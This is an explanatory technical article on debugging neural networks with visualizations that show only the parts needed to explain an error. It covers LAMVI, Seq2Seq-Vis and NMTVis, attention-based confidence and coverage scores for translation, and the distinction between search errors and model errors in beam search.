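# Debugging neural networks with visualizations of only the parts needed to explain an error

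## What a debugging view shows and what it leaves out

A neural network computes its output through many intermediate steps, most of which produce vectors, long lists of numbers that have no plain meaning to a person. When an output is wrong, a developer can use a visualization tool to look for the cause. Some tools provide a hidden-state view, which draws the vectors themselves as charts, heatmaps or two-dimensional projections. A selective view shows only the parts of the model that the developer needs to find and explain a given error, and hides most of the vectors. This design has no settled name, and most tools combine it with some view of the vectors.

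LAMVI (LAnguage Model Visual Inspector), a browser tool from 2016, is an early example. *Visual Tools for Debugging Neural Language Models* (Rong and Adar, 2016) explains it through an invented developer, Alice, who has trained word2vec on the text of *Pride and Prejudice*. Word2vec is a small neural network that gives every word a vector. It learns by predicting the words around a given word, so words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Alice looks up the nearest neighbours of "wife" and expects "husband" at the top, but the model ranks "engagement" and "marriage" above it.

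Alice inspects the vectors of these words and then the few training contexts that did most to produce the false neighbours. LAMVI's concordance view lists the sentence snippets that contain them. Many of these contexts lie farther from "wife" than the contexts behind "husband", which suggests that the context window (the number of words on either side that count as surroundings) is too wide. Alice shortens it, retrains the model and watches the ranks of the words she has marked. After a few iterations, "husband" settles in first place. The case is an illustration by the tool's designers and involves no outside user, but it shows that a diagnosis may need only a small part of the model.

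LAMVI uses a simple score to find the influential contexts. Each time training reaches a context word near "wife", the learning procedure computes a gradient, which sets how far and in what direction the vector of "wife" will move. The score is the length of that gradient. It ignores direction, so a context that drew "wife" toward "husband" can score as high as one that drew it away. Rong and Adar concede that the score has many limitations. They leave for later work a measure of which training examples put one candidate above another, which is what Alice wanted to know. They also warn that a developer may tune the model to the few words on the watch list and neglect the rest of the data, so they advise running a general benchmark as well.

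Rong and Adar hold that visualizations can give access to the black box "without requiring complete transparency", so long as they show what helps the developer decide. LAMVI does not follow this principle strictly. One panel is a heatmap of the hidden units, with a coloured cell for each number in a word's vector. Properly configured training typically ends with a few dark cells and many pale ones, and a departure from this pattern may point to a bad learning rate or a programming error. The positions of the cells mean nothing, and Rong and Adar caution that viewers may see patterns in the grid that are not there. They add that their vector displays do not directly show why one candidate ranks above another. LAMVI therefore lies somewhere between a selective view and a hidden-state view.

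Its successor, *LAMVI-2* (Rong, Luckson and Adar, 2018), is more selective about what it shows. The paper reports that with an earlier prototype, students, and probably developers too, took no interest in the vector weights of single words and cared about how words related to one another. By default, LAMVI-2 projects only a query word and its nearest neighbours onto the plane. This avoids clutter and removes some false patterns, since projecting many words into two dimensions puts more unrelated words side by side. The main new feature compares several models at once, because users of the first LAMVI lost track of how earlier settings had behaved. In a test with twelve graduate students, those using LAMVI-2 reached an average score of 0.517 on held-out data, against 0.497 for those using command-line tools. The gap and the sample are both small, and the result reflects the whole interface,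 not just the choice of what to omit.

### Debugging, understanding and teaching

*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) defines debugging a deep learning model as identifying and fixing errors in its architecture, behaviour or training data, during or after training. The developer repeatedly adjusts their understanding of the model to fit the evidence, which includes its architecture, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), performance metrics, learned features, activations and outputs. Programmers can often trace a fault in conventional software to a particular place in the code, but Spinner and colleagues point out that an error in a neural network often has no definite connection to its source. Alice's false neighbours could also have come from too few sentences about husbands, careless preprocessing of the novel or a poor learning rate.

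Debugging is one of several reasons to visualize a network. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, also lists understanding how a model reaches its decisions and what it has learned, choosing among finished models, and teaching. The survey classes LAMVI as a debugging tool. WEVI, an earlier program by Rong, was for teaching. It runs a toy word2vec model, and a student changes a setting and watches the weights respond. A nearly complete display suits that purpose because the model is tiny and the student wants to see the mechanism.

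A debugging session can stop once the developer has explained and removed the error, whereas general understanding has no obvious end point. A debugging view can therefore leave out any part of the model that has no bearing on the error, but it is hard to know which parts those are before finding the cause. Spinner and colleagues want all data from an experiment to be readily available during debugging, and their system, iNNspector, gives access to everything from whole models to single neurons. This need not conflict with Rong and Adar's principle, because a tool can store all the data and display only a little of it.

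### How a language model produces text

Word2vec has a single hidden layer, while current language models are transformers, often with dozens of layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the decoder-only transformer as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Such a model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Given the text "She is his wife and he is her", it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and "husband" should get a high probability.

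Between the lookup and the probabilities, each token's vector passes through the layers, and every layer adds to it twice. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value at any point is a hidden state, a vector that the network computes between input and output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two additions as

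$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(X_{\leq i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

where *i* is the position of the token, *l* the layer and *h* one of the layer's *H* attention heads. The formulas leave out a rescaling step that modern models apply before each block.

An attention head gathers information from other positions. For the current token, it computes attention weights over that token and all earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head uses them to take a weighted sum of transformed copies of those tokens' vectors. While the model works on the final "her" of the example, some head might give most of its weight to "wife". The feed-forward block (FFN in the formula) handles one position at a time. It compares the vector with thousands of learned patterns. Each comparison produces one neuron's activation,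 a number that scales that neuron's output vector before it is added to the sum. Heads, feed-forward blocks and neurons are all components, meaning separable parts of the model's computation.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Because the layers only add to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can rewrite a token's score as a sum of terms, one for each head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector. Each term is a simple kind of contribution, a score for how much one component's output accounts for a later vector or prediction. These terms cover only direct effects, so a head that just supplies information to a later head may have a very small term and still be indispensable.

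A decoding procedure turns the model's probabilities into text by picking tokens one after another. Taking the most probable token every time can leave the model without a good continuation. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a translation model that picks "an" when the word it needs next begins with a consonant. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the *K* best partial outputs at each step, extending each with every possible next token, and again keeping the best *K*. Suppose that "an" has a probability of 0.5 and its best continuation 0.2, while "a" has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.6. The phrase with "an" then has a probability of 0.10 and the phrase with "a" 0.24. With *K* = 1 the search keeps only "an" and misses the better phrase, which it would find with *K* = 2. The search causes this error, so a developer could study the hidden states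 for a long time without finding it.

### The size of a complete view

A moderately sized model already produces far more internal values than anyone can read. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. There is one state after each attention block and one after each feed-forward block, hence two per layer. For an input of 1,000 tokens, perhaps a page and a half of English, this gives

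32 layers × 2 states × 1,000 tokens × 4,096 dimensions = 262,144,000 numbers.

A heatmap with one pixel per number would fill more than thirty 4K monitors, which have about 8.3 million pixels each. The heatmap in LAMVI needed far fewer cells, since the word2vec vectors in the LAMVI-2 case study had between 100 and 400 dimensions. That many cells fit in a panel in the corner of a browser window.

Showing attention instead of hidden states does not solve the problem. The same Olmo model has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all. On 1,000 tokens, each head computes 500,500 weights, one for every pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token. That makes about 512 million weights in total, and showing them all would take a view roughly twice the size of the hidden-state view. Doubling the length of the text would double the number of hidden states but roughly quadruple the number of attention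 weights. Including neurons would add still more values. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists a feed-forward width of 14,336 for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that also has 32 layers. It therefore has 458,752 neurons, each with a separate activation at every token.

A debugging view can summarize a network's states instead of showing each one. *DeepSeer* (2023) deals with recurrent networks, an older type that reads a text one token at a time, and argues that displaying hundreds or thousands of individual hidden states puts a heavy mental load on the user. The tool groups similar states into a smaller number of abstract ones and draws the network as a diagram of transitions between them. The diagram covers the whole model but hides differences between states in the same group, including any that explain the error.

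### Selection by stage and by relevance

A tool's designer can decide in advance what to show, based on the model's architecture. Seq2Seq-Vis, a 2018 tool for models that convert one sequence into another, shows five stages of translation: encoding the source sentence, decoding, attention, predicting the next word, and beam search. The developer sees the same layout for every error. This approach suits models whose parts have separate functions. In the translation models of that time, the encoder worked mainly on the source language and the decoder on the target language, although Strobelt and colleagues admit that the stages are hard to separate completely. A decoder-only transformer has fewer natural divisions because its layers repeat the same pair of operations. In the Olmo example, an "attention" stage would contain all 1,024 heads.

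For each prediction, selection by relevance chooses again which parts to show. The LM Transparency Tool (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) traces a prediction back through the network and draws only the connections whose contribution exceeds a pruning threshold that the user can adjust. The argument for recalculating each time is that many heads and neurons are active only on particular inputs and are "dormant" on the rest. A fixed selection of heads would often show parts irrelevant to the sentence at hand.

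A graph that shows only the components scored as relevant will omit the faulty one if the scoring method undervalues it, and nothing on the screen will indicate the omission. A fixed layout also leaves things out, but they are always the same things, so experienced users learn what is missing. LAMVI also selects largely by relevance, but it scores training contexts rather than model components, and its watch list adds a filter that the developer sets by hand.

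Hidden-state views have continued alongside both approaches. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) shows how hidden states change in recurrent networks. More recently, *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) decodes the hidden state at each layer of a transformer into readable tokens and also draws the flow of information between components as bands. The LM Transparency Tool lets the user click on a hidden state in the pruned graph and see which vocabulary tokens it promotes. Combining the two kinds of display is useful because a graph of contributions can point to a head without showing what information the head passed on, and the developer has to decode a vector to find out.

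A developer also needs a wrong output to start from before they can build a selective view of an error. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in *DECODE* for tools used to explore sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a hidden state down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. A typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect manually, and earlier studies often checked about a hundred by hand. Kim and colleagues find that tools which start from a prompt or a concept work well for targeted exploration but are unsuited to discovering failures that nobody has noticed yet.

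## Finding the outputs that need inspection

A translation model can translate a large document far faster than anyone can check the result. If people have already translated the same sentences, a program can compare each output with their version, the reference translation. The usual measure is BLEU, which is higher when the output shares more words and short phrases with the reference. Most text has no reference, and Rikters (2018), in *Debugging Neural Machine Translations*, observes that the strangest errors often occur in text without one. For such text, the developer has to rely on signals the model already produces while translating, mainly its attention weights.

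Most neural translation systems of 2016 and 2017 were recurrent networks whose decoders computed a single set of attention weights over the source tokens for each output token, so a 20-token sentence with a 20-token translation has only 400 weights. A program can reduce these weights to one score per sentence and sort the document's sentences by that score.

### Coverage of the source sentence

If no output token gives much weight to a source word, the model has probably left that word out. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, based a coverage penalty on this idea. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight that output token *i* gives to source token *j*. The coverage of a source token is the sum of the weights it receives, $c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}$, and the penalty is

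$$CP = \beta \sum_j \ln(\min(c_j, 1))$$

where β controls its strength. Suppose that a model turns the German phrase "alte deutsche Bücher" ("old German books") into "old books", with these invented weights:

| | alte | deutsche | Bücher |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| books | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Natural logarithm | 0 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

"Deutsche" stands out, and the output is missing "German". The logarithms add up to −2.41. Multiplying by β = 0.2, the value Wu and colleagues normally used, gives a penalty of −0.48. Their system adds this penalty, which is always zero or negative, to a candidate's score, so values near zero are better.

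Wu and colleagues used the penalty to choose among candidates during beam search, not to screen finished translations. On an English–French development set, setting β to 0.2 with no other adjustment raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4. The penalty made almost no difference after they trained the model further with reinforcement learning, probably because the model had by then learned to cover the whole source. A source word with a coverage of 2.5, perhaps because the model translated it twice, adds nothing to the penalty because coverage is capped at 1.

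### A confidence score from attention weights

Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, adapted the idea to finished translations. Their coverage deviation penalty counts both too little and too much attention:

$$CDP = -\frac{1}{L_s} \sum_j \ln\left(1 + (1 - c_j)^2\right)$$

Here $L_s$ is the length of the source sentence. A word with a coverage of 2 gets the same penalty as a word with a coverage of 0, which is ln 2 (about 0.69) before dividing by $L_s$.

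Two absentmindedness penalties measure how scattered the weights are. The first looks at each output token and the second at each source token, after rescaling the weights that the source token receives so that they add up to 1 ($\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}/c_j$):

$$AP_{out} = \frac{1}{L_s} \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij} \qquad AP_{in} = \frac{1}{L_s} \sum_j \sum_i \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} \ln \tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$$

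Both are zero when each token has a single partner and fall below zero as the weights spread out. The published formulas have an extra minus sign, which would make the penalties positive, but the values that Rikters and Fishel report are negative. The confidence score is the sum CDP + AP<sub>out</sub> + AP<sub>in</sub>, so its maximum is also zero.

Rikters, Fishel and Bojar (2017), in *Visualizing Neural Machine Translation Attention and Confidence*, built the scores into a browser tool. It converts each raw score *X* into a percentage, $100 \cdot e^{-CX^2}$, where 100% is best and *C* is 1 for the coverage deviation penalty and 0.05 for the others. In one example, a Latvian sentence about 71 traffic accidents was translated as an English sentence about the European Year of Intercultural Dialogue. The translation's raw confidence score was −5.85, which converts to 18%.

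The same formulas do badly on "old books". The three penalties are about −0.20, −0.30 and −0.41, and their sum converts to a confidence of 96%. The omission has little effect on the score because the coverage deviation penalty limits how much any one missing word can lower it, and because weights cannot scatter far in a three-word sentence. The score is better at finding translations that are wrong as a whole than those missing a single adjective.

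The 2017 tool also gave very high scores to sentences that the model had copied instead of translating. An English headline about the Kepler telescope came back unchanged with a confidence of 95.44%, because every word aligned with itself. In the 2018 version, Rikters added an overlap penalty that lowers the score when the output is too similar to the source, and the headline's score fell to 25.02%. The penalty is milder for short sentences because names can make up much of the text. For example, the correct Latvian translation of "Thanks Barack Obama" is "Paldies Barack Obama".

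A developer can sort the tool's bar charts of scores and jump to a suspicious sentence. The tool then draws lines between source and output tokens, with thicker lines for larger weights, and leaves out the hidden states. Rikters recommends checking short sentences with any score under 30%. Heavy overlap between the source and the translation in a sentence of ten words or more suggests that the model left part of it untranslated, and the developer should look for training pairs whose two sides are identical and remove them. If references are available, a low BLEU score with normal confidence often means that the translation is good but differs from the reference. The tool can also show two systems' translations of the same sentence together.

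### NMTVis

*Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation* (Munz, Väth and colleagues, 2021) presents NMTVis, which uses similar scores but is meant for translators as well as for people who want to understand the model. The user uploads a document, and NMTVis lists each source sentence beside the model's translation. Above the list is a parallel-coordinates plot, which has one vertical axis per measure and one line per sentence crossing all the axes. The measures include confidence, coverage penalty, sentence length and position in the document. The user can mark a range on an axis to list only the sentences in that range. Munz and colleagues expect sentences with both low confidence and a high coverage penalty to be the most suspect. NMTVis reverses the sign of the coverage penalty used by Wu and colleagues, so its penalty is zero or positive, and lower is better.

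A second panel lists keyphrases, which are words in the document that are rare in the model's training data. Munz and colleagues demonstrate the panel on the German Wikipedia article about machine translation. The abbreviation "MÜ" (for *maschinelle Übersetzung*) occurs 29 times, and the model never translated it as "MT". This error could easily go undetected in attention scores, because an output word can align perfectly with "MÜ" and still be wrong. After finding one bad sentence, the user can sort the others by their similarity to it and look for the same mistake. A participant in the user study had suggested this function.

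Selecting a sentence opens the attention and beam-search views. The attention view draws lines between source and output words and hides the weakest. In one sentence the model skipped "zweisprachigen" ("bilingual"), and the missing lines revealed the omission even though the English read well. The beam-search view shows the candidate translations as a tree, with each word coloured by its probability. When translating the heading "Beispiele", the model repeated the word "Examples", and the correct single word appeared only after the user widened the beam from three to four. The user can choose another branch or type a word, and the model completes the sentence from there. The user can also retrain the model on the corrections. Retraining on fewer than five corrected instances of "MÜ" fixed all or almost all of the rest.

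### How many bad translations the scores find

NMTVis began as a master's thesis, *A Visual Analytics Approach for Explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kuznecov, 2018), which tested the tool's scores automatically. Kuznecov trained a recurrent model on general German–English text and had it translate 1,000 medical sentences with reference translations. He measured each translation's error with CharacTER, a score based on character-level edits, and classed as bad the 179 translations whose error was more than one standard deviation above the median. In the thesis, all penalties are positive, and higher penalties or lower confidence mean a worse score. He then sorted the document by each score, worst first, and counted how many sentences a reader would have to check to find a given share of the bad translations.

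| Sorted by | Correlation with error | Read to find 25% of bad sentences | Read to find 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absentmindedness, input | 0.47 | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Confidence | −0.46 | 7.5% | 21.2% |
| Coverage deviation | 0.42 | 8.9% | 24.2% |
| Absentmindedness, output | 0.41 | 10% | 23.7% |
| Coverage penalty | 0.16 | 19.6% | close to random |
| Sentence length | 0.11 | close to random | close to random |

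Sorting the sentences by confidence puts about 45 bad ones in the first 75, or three in five, compared with fewer than one in five in the whole document. But a reader has to go through just over half of the document to find three quarters of the bad sentences, and all of it to find every one. Kuznecov notes that extreme scores are informative but scores near the median are not. The coverage penalty probably did poorly because it adds up a penalty for every source word without dividing by sentence length, so long sentences score badly whatever their quality.

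An earlier comparison with human judgement was much less favourable. Rikters and Fishel had native Latvian speakers compare the output of two systems on 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. They measured agreement with the speakers on a scale from −1 to 1, counting only pairs in which the speakers preferred one translation. Confidence reached 0.086 into Latvian and −0.153 into English, which means it favoured the translation the speakers preferred in about 54% of pairs into Latvian and 42% into English, compared with 50% expected by chance. Kuznecov ranked different sentences from one model, some of them very bad, whereas Rikters and Fishel compared two translations of the same sentence, often with similar faults. Attention scores seem usable for deciding what to read first, but weak for choosing between two translations of the same sentence.

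Kuznecov also examined which sentences are worth correcting to adapt the model to a new field. He simulated a translator by replacing each machine translation with its reference, retrained the model after every sentence, and measured BLEU on 500 other medical sentences. Only the order of the corrections differed between runs. Starting with sentences rich in keyphrases gave the largest peak gain, 2.12 BLEU points, followed by the coverage penalty at 1.77 and a random order at 1.52. Starting with the least confident translations, which were the most likely to be wrong, gave only 1.06.

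Keyphrases also helped most with words absent from the general training data. The F1 score on these words, which accounts for both missed and wrongly added words, rose by up to 7.4 points, and by about 6 within the first 200 corrections. The model learned "Dysplasie", which occurred seven times in the corrected text, but not "rezessives", which occurred once. All these figures come from one model and one medical collection, so the ranking of the methods could change with another text.

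### Missed errors and false alarms

The attention formulas don't use the words the model chose, and a fluent translation that replaces "increases" with "reduces" can have the same attention weights as the correct one. Rikters and Fishel acknowledge that "being confident does not mean being right", and the overlap penalty helps only with copying. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) found that more focused attention agrees better with independent word alignments, but that neither focus nor agreement guarantees a good translation. Munz and colleagues suggest training a separate model, which could use more than attention, on sentences that users have already marked as wrong.

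False alarms come mostly from free translations. When a translator or a model rephrases a sentence, some words have no clear partner, and the weights scatter. Rikters and Fishel give the example of a news sentence that their annotators rated highly but that got a low confidence score. The example is less clear than they suggest, because the low score may partly reflect real omissions. In the reference, a 28-year-old chef is found dead in the stairwell of a shopping mall, while the output mentions only a man who died. The annotators were choosing between two translations, and this may have been the better of two incomplete ones.

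Newer architectures have made the signal harder to read. Rikters found that each layer of a deep network attends to only part of the sentence, and that adding the layers together appears to connect every source word to every output word. Rikters and Pinnis (2018) extended the tool to transformers in *Debugging Translations of Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation Systems*. According to the tool's code page, *SoftAlignments*, users of transformers built with the Marian toolkit must train them with guided alignments, an additional objective that teaches the attention weights to match words across the two languages.

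For a transformer, NMTVis shows only the decoder's attention to the source, taken from the second-last layer and averaged over its heads. It leaves out attention within the source and within the output. Munz and colleagues chose this layer by inspection, because the last layer gave too much weight to the final source token and the early layers connected nearly everything. The confidence and coverage scores use the same weights, so they also depend on this choice.

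In a decoder-only language model, each output token divides its attention among the instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far, instead of having a separate set of weights for the source. Its weights on the source therefore don't add up to 1. To use the coverage formulas, a developer would first have to find attention heads that align the two languages and rescale their weights.

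## Locating the stage that went wrong

Seq2Seq-Vis, the 2018 tool that displays translation in five stages, helps a developer use elimination to find which stage caused a bad translation. The developer checks the display for each stage in turn and moves on if nothing looks wrong. The remaining stage is the most likely source of the error.

Strobelt and colleagues took the idea from rule-based software, in which an analyst can find the rule that caused an error, look up the examples that motivated it, and try an alternative. A neural network has no such rules, so their tool shows the result of every stage, links the model's internal states to similar training sentences, and lets the developer change a decision and rerun the translation.

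### What the developer sees at each stage

Attention, prediction and search produce results that a person can read directly, and the tool's translation view shows them together. Source words appear in blue and output words in yellow, connected by lines whose width represents the attention weight. Each output word has a list below it of the most probable words for that position, with a bar for each probability. A tree at the bottom shows the partial translations that beam search kept.

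To reduce clutter, the tool hides the weakest quarter of the attention links for each output word. With a source sentence of 12 words, it hides three of the 12 links. It hides the same share whatever the weights are. If the weights are nearly equal, a hidden link may be almost as strong as a visible one. If one source word has nearly all the weight, eight negligible links remain on the screen as thin lines.

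The encoder and decoder produce only vectors. Early designs drew these as line charts, which the scientists advising the project rejected as too noisy. The final tool instead runs the model on 50,000 training sentences in advance and stores the hidden states, or about a million encoder states if sentences average 20 words. When the developer selects a word, the tool finds the 20 stored states closest to that word's state and shows the sentences they came from, with the matching word in red. The developer can move the red mark one word to the left or right, which helps with decoder states because they mainly prepare the next word.

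| Stage | What the developer sees | What a fault would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Training sentences with similar states for a source word | The matching words have nothing to do with the source word |
| Decode | Training sentences with similar states for an output word | The correct next word never follows the matching words |
| Attend | Weighted lines between source and output words | The thickest line leads to the wrong source word |
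| Predict | The most probable next words | The correct word is far down the list or absent |
| Search | The tree of partial translations | The correct word ranks high at its position but is missing from the tree |

*Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) sorts these faults into representation errors (encoder or decoder), alignment errors (attention) and decoding errors (prediction or search). One of the team's examples of a representation error is a sentence containing the word "seq2seq", which is not in the model's vocabulary. The attention link for the word is correct, but the word's nearest neighbours in the encoder are other unknown words.

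Some displays look faulty when the model is working properly. Strobelt and colleagues trained a small model to convert dates into a standard format, reading them letter by letter. After the letters "Ma", the neighbours are split almost evenly between dates in March and dates in May, which is correct because the next letter determines the month. In a German–English example, the output word "he" is linked to both "er" and "gesprochen" ("spoken"), which is at the far end of the clause, because models of this type often attend to the word they will translate next.

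In *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Ghader and Monz (2019) looked up the ten nearest neighbours of each encoder state and counted how many were synonyms, antonyms, or broader or narrower terms of the source word in WordNet, a lexical database, or its German counterpart. In recurrent models, only 24% of the neighbours were related in this way for English source text and 51% for German, compared with 67% and 74% in transformers. All four models translated competently, so a list of mostly unrelated words is weak evidence of an encoder fault, at least in a recurrent model. A developer would learn more by comparing the list with the lists for words that the model translates correctly.

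### The untranslated "dunkel"

The main case in the Seq2Seq-Vis paper involves a German–English model trained on a small dataset. The source sentence is "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which means "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets". The model translates it as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", omitting "dunkel" ("dark").

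The developer starts with the encoder. Most of the 20 neighbours of "dunkel" are similar uses of the word or its variants, so the encoder seems to have represented the word well. A few neighbours, such as "db", look like noise in the training data and may be worth cleaning up.

In the decoder, the states for "gets" and "streets" lie close together and share neighbours. When the developer moves the red mark one word to the right, it falls on "dark", "darker" and "darkness". The decoder is therefore ready to produce "dark" after either word, and both positions make sense in English, as in "when it gets dark in the streets" or "when it gets to the streets turning dark".

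The attention display has a thick line to "dunkel" at the position after "gets", so the model is drawing on the correct source word. The top prediction for that position is "to", and "dark" is second with almost the same probability. Strobelt and colleagues consider this a minor local mistake that beam search should correct. However, "dark" does not appear in any branch of the search tree, so they conclude that the beam was too narrow and that the search discarded the better sentence.

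To test this, the developer clicks on "dark" in the list of predictions. The tool holds the output fixed up to and including that word, and beam search continues from there to produce the correct translation. The developer can record the case with its likely cause and local repair, and look for a general solution later.

### How a close second choice drops out

Beam search can drop a word that is a close second at its position because it compares whole partial outputs, including those that begin differently. In this invented example, *K* = 2 and the search has kept "it gets", with a probability of 0.50, and "it comes", with 0.31. After "it gets", the model gives "to" a probability of 0.36 and "dark" 0.30. After "it comes", it gives "to" a probability of 0.50. All other candidates score lower. The search therefore keeps "it gets to" (0.18) and "it comes to" (0.155) and drops "it gets dark"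 (0.15).

| Partial output | Score | Probability of best continuation | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| it gets to | 0.50 × 0.36 = 0.180 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| it comes to | 0.31 × 0.50 = 0.155 | 0.4 | 0.062 |
| it gets dark | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.150 | 0.9 | 0.135 |

The search keeps the two highest scores in the second column and cuts "it gets dark", which scores 0.005 too low to stay in the beam. It then returns an output with a final score of 0.090. With *K* = 3, it would have kept all three and found the best output, which scores 0.135. The same mechanism could explain the published case. A developer who saw only the list of predictions after "it gets" would see "dark" ranked second and might expect a beam of two to include it.

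### What elimination assumes

Elimination works if only one stage is faulty and each display shows enough to rule its stage out. In the "dunkel" case, the mistranslation required both a narrow beam and a prediction stage that ranked "to" above "dark". Strobelt and colleagues attribute the error to the search, but a developer could equally blame the prediction stage and retrain the model until "dark" comes first. Strobelt and colleagues also ruled out the encoder and decoder after a quick look at 20 sentences for each, with no measure of what a normal list would contain.

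Training also adjusts the weights in all the stages together to reduce the final error. The decoder can therefore learn to compensate for weaknesses in the encoder, and a stage that looks odd by itself may work well with the others.

Faults are hard to assign even in systems whose parts were trained separately. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions images in three steps. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into candidate captions, and a reranker picks the best one. In one case, all three parts contributed to a caption that mentioned a blender that was not there. The detector had included "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score.

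To find out which component was most worth improving, Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output by hand, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output. Other workers judged the captions for 1,000 images.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

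Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. No single correction helped nearly as much as correcting everything. Some corrections made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, after workers removed the wrong word "computer" from the detector's list, the language model assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses and described a person instead.

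This method depends on intermediate results that people can read and correct. In Seq2Seq-Vis, a developer can choose a different output word or overwrite the attention weights, but nobody can write a correct encoder state by hand. The developer can therefore test the later stages by changing them, but can only inspect the encoder and decoder states.

Forcing a word can also hide faults in earlier stages. Suppose the encoder had garbled "dunkel" and the model gave "dark" a very low probability. If the developer forced "dark" anyway, the decoder might still continue with "in the streets", since this is a natural way to finish the English sentence. The developer would then learn little about the search from the correct output. In a summarization example from the same paper, forcing "on" in place of "for" made the model insert the phrase "on world leaders", and different forced words produced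 summaries of five to thirteen words. A successful forced choice shows that the model can finish the sentence correctly from that point, which is useful for a repair, but it doesn't show why the model did not get there by itself.

### Search errors and model errors

Translation researchers define "search error" more strictly than as a word missing from the tree. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, defines a search error as a case where the decoder fails to find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as one where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. A developer can tell the two apart by comparing the total scores of the original and forced outputs. The search missed the forced output if it scores higher, but even a perfect search would have rejected it if it scores lower. Strobelt and colleagues say the sentence with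 "dark" is more probable overall, but they do not report the two totals.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, counted both kinds of error using a search guaranteed to find the highest-scoring translation. The search starts from the score of an ordinary beam-search result and explores one branch at a time. Because adding a word to a partial translation can only lower its probability, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its score falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. They applied it to a transformer translating 2,169 English sentences into German.

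| Decoding method | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, *K* = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was empty. Every extra word lowers an output's total probability, and the model did not give ending the sentence immediately a low enough probability to offset this. Beam search produced good translations only because it failed to find the empty outputs. A larger transformer did better, but its most probable output was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

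Without more evidence, a search error is therefore a poor explanation for a bad translation. With a beam of ten, this model's search missed the highest-scoring output for 57.7% of sentences, including many that the model translated well. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to outputs of the same length as the beam-search result, BLEU stayed at 37.0 on the subset they could test, so most of the missed outputs of that length were evidently no better than those beam search had found.

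Widening the beam does not reliably fix the error either. Going from *K* = 10 to *K* = 100 lowered the rate of search errors only to 53.62% and took ten times as long. In the 2019 survey, BLEU for an English–German transformer peaked at a beam width of ten and fell at larger widths because the translations became too short. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists this "beam search curse" among the problems of neural translation. A developer who widens the beam to recover "dark" should therefore check a larger set of sentences before keeping the change.

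Which stage is more likely to fail depends on the task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) examined models that produce inflected forms of words, such as "walked" from "walk". The empty output almost never had the highest probability, and choosing the most probable symbol at each step often found the most probable form. In such a system, a wrong output more often suggests a fault in the model than in the search.

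### Search trees for prompts

Some later tools keep only the last two stages. *Revealing the Unwritten* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2023) presents generAItor, a workspace for language models that continue a prompt. Its main display is the beam-search tree, in which each branch is a possible continuation and the edges encode the probability of the next token. The user can highlight related words, collapse the tree to words from a chosen list, or insert several alternatives into a prompt and compare the resulting trees.

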